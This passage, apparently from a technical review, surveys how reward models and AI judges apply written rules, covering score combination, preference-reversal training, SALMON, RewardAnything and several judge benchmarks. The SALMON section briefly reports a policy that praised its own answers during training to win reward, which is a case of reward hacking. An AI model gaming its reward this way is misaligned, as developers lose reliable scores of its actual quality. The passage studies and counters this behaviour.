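Whether this causes trouble depends on how a developer combines the rules. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for a rubric, a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. The constants do no harm in a weighted sum or in Xue's average, because they add the same amount to every answer to the question.

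If a developer takes the lowest score instead, so that an answer can't make up for breaking one rule by excelling at another, the shift changes which answer wins. With the scores in the table, the short answer's lowest score is 0.3 and the long answer's is 0.5, so the long answer wins. After the shift of 3, the lowest scores are 2.0 and 0.5, so the short answer wins. The two reward models have identical losses on every possible preference pair, yet they would train the policy in opposite directions. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes the same problem for groups of ordinary reward models, where it makes the minimum or median score meaningless.

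Changing the rule during training can cause similar trouble. Some reinforcement learning set-ups compare each score with a running average of recent scores. If the developer switches to a rule that produces scores 3 points higher, almost every answer will look better than average for a while, and training will reinforce good and bad answers alike. Set-ups that compare only answers to the same question under the same rule avoid this. Even then, a rising reward curve after a rule change is not evidence that the policy has improved.

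The sizes of the gaps matter too, and a weighted sum does not correct for differences between them. Unlike the constant, the gap affects the loss, and the best gap depends on how consistent the labels are. Suppose annotators agree 95% of the time about which answer is briefer but only 65% of the time about which is funnier. (Pitis and colleagues give about 65% as the agreement on ordinary preference questions.) The loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9 for brevity and 0.6 for humour. If a developer gives the two rules equal weights, brevity will count almost five times as much, only because people find it easier to judge.

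There are several partial remedies. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair towards an average of zero. This would centre the scores under each rule, but a rule that almost all answers break would then look much like one that almost all answers follow. Glaese and colleagues had to add Sparrow's rule scores to those of a preference model with a different range, so they subtracted a running mean from each and divided by a running standard deviation. Doing this separately for every rule would even out the gaps, but it would also stretch the scores of a rule on which the answers hardly differ, until noise counted as much as real differences under other rules.

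Training on yes-or-no labels for single answers fixes the constant added to the score. Adding 3 to Wang and colleagues' score would raise a 50% chance of "Yes" to 95%, which increases the loss if only half of such answers satisfy the principle. A probability therefore has the same meaning under every rule, though some rules are easier to satisfy than others. In Sparrow's data, 41% of ratings for the rule on feelings and opinions found a violation, compared with 8% for the rule on legal advice, so a 90% chance of compliance is high for the first rule and ordinary for the second.

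Instruction-following in chatbots doesn't have this problem. A language model also computes raw scores for its possible next tokens, but it converts them into probabilities before it picks a token, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. The user sees only text, and a user who asks for a short answer and then a detailed one doesn't need to combine the two. A reward model's raw scores go straight into a calculation, often alongside scores for other rules. The model can therefore rank answers perfectly under each rule and still give the policy the wrong reward when a developer combines the scores.

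## Training reward models to follow rules they have not seen

Pitis and colleagues built a data set of preference reversals to test whether a reward model uses the rule it is given. Each item has one question, two good answers and two rules, and the better answer depends on the rule.

### Pairs in which the rule decides the winner

One item is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamin C and the Canadian origin of Hawaiian pizza, while the other covers sales, menus and supply chains. The first answer is better under a rule calling for nutritional and historical facts, and the second under a rule calling for discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. Nobody could say which answer is better without a rule, so a model that ignores the rule will be right about half the time.

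GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rules and the answers. Pitis and colleagues told it to write two rules about different qualities, not direct opposites, and two answers that reasonable people would both call good. It then checked its own proposals and rejected many of them. The finished set has 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing, and no question appears in both. Each rule comes both as a one-sentence criterion and as a "scenario", a short story about the user (such as a student preparing for a business competition) from which the reward model has to work out what matters. Pitis and colleagues judged 100 items of each kind without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. They concede that the items are rather easy, because they preferred clear cases to subtle ones.

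The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly. The last column is for Multifaceted Bench, a test made by another group, in which different system prompts for the same question serve as the rules. Without a rule, every model in the table scored between 49% and 52% on all three tests.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.9 | 63.4 | 56.6 |
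| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Mistral RM 7B, an ordinary reward model | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral RM after training on reversed pairs | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |

### What a reward model gets from instruction tuning

The four Llama rows compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Pitis and colleagues asked each model to rate one answer at a time from 1 to 7, without reasoning first. Under a one-sentence criterion, the instruction-tuned version was 17 points more accurate than the base model at 8 billion parameters and 20 points more at 70 billion. None of these models was trained specifically as a reward model, so this is fairly direct evidence that instruction tuning helps models score by a rule.

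Some of the gain probably comes from the instruction-tuned models being better at rating answers in general. They also beat the base models, by 8 to 20 points, on three sets of ordinary preferences with no rule in the input. But on reversed pairs, a model can't use that skill unless it also uses the rule, so the instruction-tuned models must at least be able to do both.

The result for Mistral RM is more surprising. Mistral RM is a scalar reward model, made by training an instruction-tuned model on ordinary preference pairs. That training did not reward the model for staying sensitive to written rules, yet it ranked 86.7% of the pairs correctly when given the criterion. Apparently, a model can keep an ability it gained from instruction tuning even after it is trained to output a number instead of text.

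The way Pitis and colleagues presented the rule may explain much of this. Their template asks the assistant for the response that an evaluator using the rule would score highest. The rule therefore looks like part of the request, and an ordinary reward model has already learned to prefer answers that do what the request asks. For a rule such as "use a formal tone", scoring by the rule is the same as checking whether the answer did as asked. This would help less with a rule that no user would plausibly write, and Pitis and colleagues found that models often failed to apply rules asking for nonsense or for bad answers.

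Scenarios were harder than criteria for every model. GPT-4 Turbo scored 15 points lower on scenarios, even though it had written them. Its scores in both columns are a little too low because it gave whole numbers from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke the resulting ties at random.

### Why reversed pairs work as training data

Suppose a reward model ignores the rule. The gap d between its scores for answers A and B is then the same under both rules. A should win under one rule and B under the other, so the two Bradley-Terry losses are ln(1 + e^−d) and ln(1 + e^d). Their average is

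½ · [ln(1 + e^−d) + ln(1 + e^d)] = ½ · ln(2 + e^d + e^−d).

The sum e^d + e^−d is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 2. A model that ignores the rule therefore does best by scoring both answers equally, which gives an average loss of ½ · ln 4 = ln 2, or about 0.693. If it prefers one answer by 2 points, its average loss rises to 1.13. Training can get below 0.693 only by making the scores depend on the rule. For example, a model that uses the rule to put A ahead by 2 under one rule and behind by 2 under the other can bring the loss down to 0.13.

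Ordinary preference pairs with a rule attached are much less effective at teaching a model to use the rule. If the rule favours the generally better answer in 95% of pairs, a model can ignore it and still reach a loss of 0.20. Only the other 5% of pairs train the model to follow the rule, and a few wrong labels could overwhelm that signal.

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM on one randomly chosen rule from each item, so the model did not always see an item in both directions. The argument still holds on average, because the answers alone don't show which rule was chosen. They mixed in 13,333 ordinary pairs with bland rules such as "Overall quality", presumably so that the model would keep a default standard. The model did keep one, since its accuracy without a rule fell by at most 0.4 points on the three sets of ordinary preferences, and rose by 2 on one of them.

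The rise from 86.7% to 98.5% overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar rules. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new rules for the test questions, but it drew them from the same list of 40 categories as the training rules, and it also wrote the answers. Multifaceted Bench is a better test because its rules come from elsewhere. The score on that test rose from 67.9% to 78.7%, a smaller but still substantial gain. The highest achievable score there may be well below 100%, since its makers didn't design it for comparing answers in pairs and some labels are probably doubtful. A reward model built on the much smaller Gemma 2B improved by a similar amount, from 59.7% to 68.1%.

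Pitis and colleagues also trained Mistral RM on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, the training data for the Prometheus family of open judge models, which receive a written rule. The rule hardly matters in the companion test set, where Prometheus-2 picked the right answer 95.0% of the time without the rule and 95.1% with it. Training on the Preference Collection raised Mistral RM's accuracy on reversed criteria only from 86.7% to 90.8%, and lowered its accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%.

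Research on instruction tuning left open whether training tasks must be impossible to solve without reading the instruction, and this comparison comes close to testing that directly. For reward models, such tasks clearly seem to help. The two training sets also differ in their questions and in the style of their rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. But results from a third mixture also suggest that such tasks help. It included Multifaceted Bench's training set, which has several system prompts for each question, but none of the reversed pairs from Pitis and colleagues. Training on it gave 93.1% accuracy on reversed criteria and 86.1% on scenarios, compared with 79.8% on scenarios for the Preference Collection alone.

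### SALMON's sampled and negated rules

A year earlier, Sun and colleagues had done something similar with a different method. They had their initial policy write two answers to each of 9,800 prompts. For each rule on a list, they then asked the same model which answer was better by that rule. The preference score was the difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers to cancel any bias toward the first position.

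Each training example used several randomly drawn rules, some replaced with negative versions. The rule with the largest score gap set the label for the whole list.

Their own example has three rules. For simplicity, it gives each answer a separate score under each rule:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Favours, as drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical, drawn in its negative version | 3 | 5 | A by 2 |
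| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 |

B is more ethical than A by 2 points. The list contains the negative version of the Ethical rule, so that gap counts in A's favor, and because it is the largest gap, A wins. If the list contained the positive version instead, B would win, even with the same question, answers and other two rules. Randomly negating rules therefore creates preference reversals without anyone writing new answers. How closely the ln 2 argument applies depends on how often the deciding rule is negative, and it applies in full when that happens half the time.

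The method has some odd consequences. With all three rules positive, A's and B's scores both add up to 11 and two of the rules favour A, but the method labels B as better. The reward model therefore learns to follow whichever rule separates the two responses most, whereas a developer who lists three rules probably wants all of them to count. The negative rules are also not true opposites of the positive ones. Under the positive version of Concise, an answer should be direct and succinct, and under the negative version it should avoid addressing the task. A long-winded answer that addresses the task fails both, yet the method reverses the label and so treats it as the winner under the negative rule.

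Sun and colleagues tested the finished reward model on three sets of answer pairs labelled by people, changing only the rules in its input. Two sets come from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For the third, they took the helpfulness pairs and added a sentence, apparently to the worse answer, saying that the response is helpful, accurate and safe.

| Rules in the input | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Self-praise added |
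|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rules | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Safety rules | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Rules against known tricks | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| None (ordinary reward model) | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |

The rules clearly steer the scores. Replacing the helpfulness rules with safety rules lowers the helpfulness score by 13 points and raises the harmlessness score by 7. But even the best rule for each of these two test sets raises the score less than a point above the ordinary reward model's. The ordinary model can't be switched between helpfulness and safety, but it does about as well on both sets without switching.

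The last column has the best evidence that SALMON's reward model can apply an unseen rule. Sun and colleagues wrote the rules against tricks after noticing that a policy praised its own answers during training. One rule is that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response. Adding these rules to the input raised accuracy from 17.3% to 89.8% without any change to the reward model's parameters.

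However, the ordinary reward model scored 56.3% on those pairs, so training on rules had first made the problem much worse. The labels are a likely cause, because the model that supplied them was right on only 20.0% of the pairs with self-praise when Sun and colleagues asked it directly which answer was more helpful. The reward model seems to have learned this weakness from its labeller along with the ability to apply rules. A developer has to notice such a weakness before writing a rule against it.

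### RewardAnything

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 rules by hand for RewardAnything, their generative reward model. The rules cover the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. The training set has only about 4,000 examples, but each contains a list of answers, which gives about 173,000 pairs in total.

For the test set, ten language models wrote the answers, each instructed to follow the relevant rule. Four strong models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored every answer from 1 to 5 and ranked the answers. In each judge's ranking, a program found the longest series of answers whose order at least three of the four judges supported. It used the longest of these series as the core of the correct ranking. The training data came from much the same process.

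The reward model was then itself trained with reinforcement learning, as a policy usually is. It started as Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. For each example it generated 20 evaluations, and a program compared them with the consensus. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then made evaluations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Format, such as whether the scores were readable and matched the ranking, counted for 15% of the reward, and agreement with the consensus counted for 85%. The agreement part gave credit for near misses and penalized some errors more than others. If the correct scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, ranking B above A lowers the reward more than ranking C above B. It also compared the spread of the scores with the spread in the consensus, so that the model would use the whole scale.

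The test, RABench, combines the 50 remaining rules with questions from an existing benchmark. Two people checked each consensus ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly. GPT-4.1, a much more expensive model to run, managed 82.5%. Yu and colleagues then took parts of the method away one at a time:

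| Version | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| No reward for format | 78.5 |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2 |
| No reasoning before scoring | 73.9 |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 71.3 |
| No rules in training or testing | 67.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3 |

A version that never received a rule still got 67.4%, far above the 50% it would get on reversed pairs. This is probably because all the answers to a question were attempts to follow the same rule, and a strong model tends to write the better answer whatever the rule is. An ordinary scalar reward model, FsfairX, reached 71.4%, the same as Qwen3-8B. So on this test, the rules add roughly 14 points to RewardAnything's accuracy.

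The labels are a more serious problem because GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to set them and were then tested on them, so each was graded partly against its own judgments. RewardAnything also has an advantage, since it learned from thousands of judgments by the same four models. Some of its gain over Qwen3-8B, which had no such training, may come from learning to agree with those models rather than from using the rules better. The human check only partly solves this problem, because people who only accept or reject a ranking will probably accept some that they would not have produced themselves.

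Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 72.8%, even though it had helped set the labels. Unusable output may have lowered its score. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, another test, it scored 36.6%, well below chance, which looks more like a failure to produce usable output than poor judgement.

RM-Bench is helpful here because its labels don't come from the four judges. Its hard section pairs correct but plain answers with wrong answers that have more detail and formatting. Yu and colleagues gave the models a rule that put correctness ahead of length and presentation. RewardAnything scored 84.4% on the hard section and Qwen3-8B scored 74.4%, so RewardAnything learned more from its training than its labellers' preferences. But this was only one rule, and much of the overall gain came from mathematics and code, where the model may just have become better at finding mistakes.

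None of these experiments tested reward models on whole types of rule that were missing from training, as FLAN was tested on whole types of task. Yu and colleagues held out individual rules, but their test rules belong to the same five categories as the training rules and come from the same authors. They didn't compare training on 50 rules with training on 100, and neither Pitis and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison. Reward models can clearly apply new rules that resemble those they were trained on, but how far this extends to different kinds of rules, and how much variety in the training rules it takes, is still mostly a guess.

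### The failure of supervised fine-tuning

Instruction tuning uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given responses. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on their rule data, its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 62.3%. If that result held generally, it would weaken the analogy, because the method that taught chatbots to follow new instructions would make reward models worse at following new rules.

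Yu and colleagues think the supervised model memorized its examples, but two other features of its training could explain much of the gap. The training examples contain scores and rankings but apparently no reasoning, so a model that copied them would learn to give its verdict at once. RewardAnything itself scored 8 points lower without reasoning. Copying also treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1, since both are the wrong token. In the reinforcement learning version, rewarding only exact matches lowered the score by almost 4 points. Yu and colleagues give too little detail about the supervised run to settle which explanation is right.

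They compare this run to SALMON, but the comparison is loose. Like the model of Pitis and colleagues, SALMON's reward model learned from fixed labels through the Bradley-Terry loss, and it never copied any text. Both models could apply rules that were absent from their training, so a scalar reward model doesn't need reinforcement learning to follow rules.

Prometheus-2 is a better check because it does learn by copying text. Its developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300,000 examples they made with GPT-4's help. It writes detailed feedback before giving its verdict. In tests by Pitis and colleagues, it ranked 79.9% of reversed pairs correctly when given a criterion and 67.5% when given a scenario. Copying can therefore produce an evaluator that applies new rules much better than chance, at least when the examples include the reasoning.

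Prometheus scored 62.3%, however, while Mistral RM scored 86.7% with no training on rules. Pitis and colleagues had to leave out the reference answer that Prometheus normally receives, which may have lowered its score. A simpler explanation is that most of its 300,000 training examples could probably be judged correctly without the rule, since it scores 95% on its own test set without it. The low score therefore looks like a failure of this particular training method. Whether a model needs the rule to get its training examples right seems to matter more than whether the training is supervised.

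### How accurately current judges apply single rules

Many developers prompt a general-purpose judge instead of training a reward model. Two benchmarks measure how well this works by testing one rule at a time.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that accept images as well as text. Each of the 425 items has an image, a question, two answers and several criteria, such as completeness, clarity or the absence of invented details. Nine doctoral students, three per item, compared the answers on one criterion at a time, and the team kept only judgements on which the students largely agreed. In 315 items, at least two criteria favour different answers. The items are harder than average because the team had discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality.

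OpenAI's o4-mini did best. On open-ended questions, such as describing a picture, it judged 69.7% of individual criteria correctly but got every criterion right on only 32.8% of items. On reasoning problems, the figures were 80.9% and 53.2%. Whole-item accuracy is lower mostly because each item has an average of 3.3 or 3.4 criteria, all of which must be judged correctly. If errors were independent, the single-criterion accuracies would give whole-item accuracies of about 30% and 49%.

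When criteria conflicted, so that people preferred one answer under one criterion and the other answer under another, o4-mini matched both preferences 43% of the time on open-ended questions and 66% on reasoning problems. Always favouring the same answer would score 0%, and guessing would score 25%. In about a third of the open-ended items with a conflict, o4-mini's verdict did not change between any of the conflicting criteria. It seems to have judged the two answers overall and repeated that verdict for each criterion.

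Training on overall preferences can strengthen this habit. UnifiedReward, a judge built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was more accurate than the original model on single criteria for reasoning problems (59.5% against 55.3%). But when criteria conflicted, its verdict changed at all in only 22% of cases, down from 66% for the original. Two other judges built from the same model showed smaller and more mixed effects. Xiong and colleagues also tested three versions trained by reinforcement learning to answer reasoning problems correctly, and these also became less sensitive to conflicts between criteria. Reinforcement learning seems to help with rules only when the reward depends on using them.

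*RUBRICEVAL*, a benchmark by Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), gives text-only judges a simpler task. The judge receives an instruction, a response and one rule, such as whether a list runs from the oldest item to the newest, and decides whether the response satisfies the rule. The rules spell out what the instruction asked for, so they never conflict with the user's request. The team started with 20,685 rules that people had written or checked, and set aside those on which four judges agreed straight away. If the judges agreed after a second look at the single rule, the case went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed their arguments, and the case went into the hard set if those two models agreed.

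On the easy set, GPT-4o scored 84.4% and Qwen3-8B scored 81.7%. These figures average the accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied rules, so random guessing or always answering yes would score 50%. On the hard set, GPT-4o fell to 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, while GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

The order of the models on the hard set is not very reliable. The team used o3 to set the labels, which inflates its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the set. In every case, at least one of them was wrong, so they could not have averaged more than 75% when the team chose the cases. People who checked a sample of labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them. The hard set contains only 1,452 of more than 20,000 cases, so judges' accuracy on typical rules is much higher than these scores. Laboratories have also released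 stronger models since.

GPT-4.1 scored much higher when it judged one rule at a time, and reasoning first also helped. On a mixture of easy and hard cases, it scored 82.2% with reasoning when it judged each rule separately, but 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. Without reasoning, the figures were 75.5% and 63.4%. Chatbots also do worse with many instructions at once, so reward models seem to share this weakness. Judging each rule separately avoids the problem but is expensive, because a rubric of 20 rules needs 20 calls to the judge for every answer.

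When a judge grades responses against the whole list of rules at once, without reasoning, the scores can depend more on the choice of judge than on the quality of the responses. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from one small model this way. The share of rules marked as satisfied ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges graded each rule separately, with reasoning, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

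## When a rule contradicts the model's own idea of a good answer

Most rules a developer would write for a reward model ask for qualities that preference training already favours, such as accuracy, clarity or a direct answer. A model that ignores such a rule and scores general quality will therefore give much the same results as one that applies it.

The criterion hardly matters on Preference Bench, a Prometheus test set. In tests by Pitis and colleagues, adding it raised Mistral RM's accuracy only from 89.4% to 91.5%. High accuracy on a test like this is almost no evidence that a model used the criterion.

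On some tests, a model hardly needs a sense of quality either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models reading only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets. It also measured how seven judges reacted to small edits. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when an edit altered what they were supposed to be judging.

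A rule that always matches the model's default changes nothing in training. Developers write rules mainly because the default is wrong for their product, so the most important cases are those where the two conflict. Several teams have deliberately created such cases.

### Rules that ask for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs and added a rule that the labellers never had in mind. One, the negative rule, was that the user wanted bad examples, so poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that ignores this rule agrees with the labels as often as it would without any rule. A model that follows it completely reverses every choice, so agreement of 72% would become 28%. Another, the nonsense rule, described a game of nonsense and called for random ratings, which should bring agreement to 50%.

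The pairs came from Preference Bench and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The table gives the percentage of labels each model matched.

| Model | Arena, no rule | Arena, nonsense | Arena, negative | Preference Bench, no rule | Preference Bench, nonsense | Preference Bench, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B, an ordinary reward model | 77.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 88.8 | 59.7 | 46.7 |
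| Mistral RM 7B, an ordinary reward model | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 89.4 | 80.8 | 50.5 |
| Mistral RM after training on reversed pairs | 77.2 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 91.3 | 54.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7 | 54.3 | 69.8 | 88.3 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 49.3 | 30.9 |

The two ordinary reward models mostly kept their default preferences on the Chatbot Arena pairs. UltraRM still chose the answer people preferred 71.9% of the time when instructed to reward bad answers. On Preference Bench, both models fell to about 50%, so the rule affected their choices but did not reverse them overall. GPT-4 Turbo's choices shifted about three quarters of the way from ignoring the negative rule to following it completely. Llama 3 8B Instruct's choices hardly changed, although it had ranked 85% of the reversed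 pairs correctly when given the criterion.

Training on reversed pairs helped, but less than the model's 98.5% accuracy on new reversed pairs would suggest. On Chatbot Arena, the trained model got only about halfway to full obedience. This is probably because both answers in a reversed pair are good, so the model has no strong default preference and the rule only has to break a near tie. When one answer is plainly worse, the rule has to overcome a large gap in the scores, and the training included no such cases.

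The nonsense results are harder to interpret. A scalar reward model always gives the same text the same score, so at best its scores are unrelated to quality. GPT-4 Turbo could have reached 50% just by rating both answers the same, because the team broke its ties at random. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell to 28.9% on Preference Bench, perhaps because the rule also required the response to make no sense, which is a reason to prefer the worse answer.

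Few developers want a reward model that scores bad answers higher, and a model might fail to follow such a rule only because the rule is so unusual. In another experiment by Pitis and colleagues, closer to normal use, GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the reversed-pair test set from the viewpoint of five invented users. Without a user profile, the trained reward model agreed with the labels for two of these users only 31.3% and 37.0% of the time, so its default preferences usually conflicted with theirs. With the profile, it agreed 81.5% and 80.1% of the time. A reward model can evidently follow a standard that a real user might hold even when it contradicts the model's default, at least when both answers are decent.

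### Reversing what the criterion means

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict flips when the criterion is reversed and the answer stays the same. The team sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the team checked the results by hand. A judge then decided whether the answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

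These poor figures are weak evidence about judges in general, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, and most of its failures were of one kind. For Gemma's answers, it marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet in 82.4% of cases, and both as met in only 0.8%. It therefore seems to have defaulted to "not met" whatever the criterion, rather than rewarding general quality.

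Some of those double rejections may be correct. If a criterion asks for the right starting dose of a drug and the reversed version asks for a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. SALMON's negative rules had the same flaw. A manual check would catch reversals that make no sense, but it would probably miss some pairs that an answer can fail together.

A companion experiment suggests that the judge was also bad at the task itself. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that broke it. The judge classified both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25% for both outcomes. A judge this unreliable would also often miss a change in the rule.

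They also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. The classifiers had a balanced accuracy between 80% and 88%, where guessing would score 50%. Some of this is expected, because some criteria are hard and most answers fail them. But it means a judge could reproduce many of its verdicts without reading the answer.

Better evidence comes from models built to check compliance with written rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company kept personal data for 400 days although a rule required deletion within 90. A guard model (a classifier that screens text for violations) correctly flags the case. It also flags the case when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

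Some of the guards that Sadhu and colleagues tested never receive the rule, so their verdicts could not change with it. Latent Policy Guard does receive the rule, and it identified the governing clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time. Yet its verdict barely changed when the team swapped that clause for a permissive one. They call this rule blindness.

They confirmed it with a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and another might require it to keep them for at least a year. Deleting after 60 days satisfies the first rule and breaks the second, while deleting after 400 days does the reverse. A model therefore needs both the rule and the scenario to predict the label. Ordinary compliance benchmarks often lack this property. On four of the seven the team examined, a model that counted words and never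 received the policy did so well that the benchmark could not show whether other models had used the rule.

### Reversing only the numbers

In these experiments, changing the rule also changes which answer deserves the higher score, so a disputed label can always explain part of a failure. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the criteria the same and reversing the scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. A judge that follows the rubric should give a 1 to an answer it would otherwise have given a 5. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it back to the usual scale, where it should match the judge's score under the original rubric.

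A judge sometimes gives a different score when it grades the same answer again, even with settings that always pick the most probable next token, so two sets of scores won't match perfectly. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal rubric twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline.

The open model Gemma-4-31B, for example, graded 1,600 summaries from the SummEval data set. Its two normal runs agreed on 97.7% of scores, while its normal and reversed runs agreed on 80.8%. Reversing the scale therefore changed about 17 more scores per hundred than repeating the run did. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4, the normal and reversed runs agreed on 81.9% of scores, but its two normal runs agreed on only 86.2%. The drop was about 4 percentage points, a quarter of Gemma's. Without the baseline from repeated normal runs, the two judges would have looked equally reliable.

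Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop was larger than 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations. Kim and colleagues chose that threshold to allow for ordinary variation. In 25 of those 30, the whole confidence interval lay above zero. Some newer models did much better than the older gpt-4o-mini. For example, gpt-5.4 had a drop of 0.042 on SummEval and zero on JudgeBench, compared with 0.249 and 0.161 for gpt-4o-mini. But gpt-5.4 still had a drop of 0.155 on MT-Bench, where the scale runs from 1 to 10 and exact matches are harder. The estimates for the OpenAI models are rather imprecise. On BiGGen-Bench, gpt-5-mini had a drop of 0.008, but the confidence interval reaches 0.100.

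A changed score may be a small error, since a 4 that becomes a 5 counts as much as a 1 that becomes a 5. Gemma's scores ranked the systems that wrote the summaries almost identically under the normal and reversed scales, with a rank correlation of 0.963. On BiGGen-Bench, gpt-4o-mini's two rankings had a correlation of only 0.286, so reversing the scale changed the ranking a great deal.

The drops were usually largest for coherence and relevance and smallest for factual consistency with the source text. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge follows the rubric more closely when it can check an answer against something external, but the results for safety don't fit this, even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

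A developer can avoid most of this trouble by using high numbers for good answers. Averaging the normal score with the converted one also helps. It brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but it requires scoring each answer twice, and some of the gain may arise because averaging any two scores reduces noise. The result is more worrying as evidence of how judges handle written instructions. A habit from training altered many of the scores even though the rubric plainly says that 1 means excellent, a convention that doesn't conflict with a model's idea of quality.

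### Judges' own readings of the criteria

A judge can also fail less noticeably, by misinterpreting the criterion it was told to apply. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that judges confused one criterion with another. In a review of the field, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) cite this as evidence that judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Fluency and relevance are among the criteria that judges confuse.

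A much larger study, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture of single criteria. Its 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then separately on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes, after the team had excluded two judges with a strong bias towards the answer in one position. If each judge's attribute verdicts only echoed its overall preference, such judges would have disagreed on most attributes. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home workout plan was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

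Agreement was below average on some attributes, though. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on final-answer correctness in only 66.0% of comparisons and on factual accuracy in only 64.2%. These attributes are close to what most people mean by a good answer, so a judge may be less able to separate them from its overall preference.

Judges differ more in how they weigh the attributes. For each judge, Cao and colleagues fitted the attribute weights that best predicted its overall choices. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. Naming the important attributes in a rubric did not reliably change the weights. With one small model, a rubric of six attributes made the verdicts more accurate but moved the weights further from the intended ones.

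Keeping the judge's attribute verdicts unchanged and combining them with weights learned from labelled examples worked better. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. A developer who cares about the balance between criteria should probably ask the judge about each one separately and combine the verdicts with a formula.

Other work also finds that a judge's overall verdict can depend only weakly on its scores for individual criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which those scores explained 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, even with formulas that let the criteria interact. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports that judges apply their own priorities when a rubric doesn't settle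 which answer is better.

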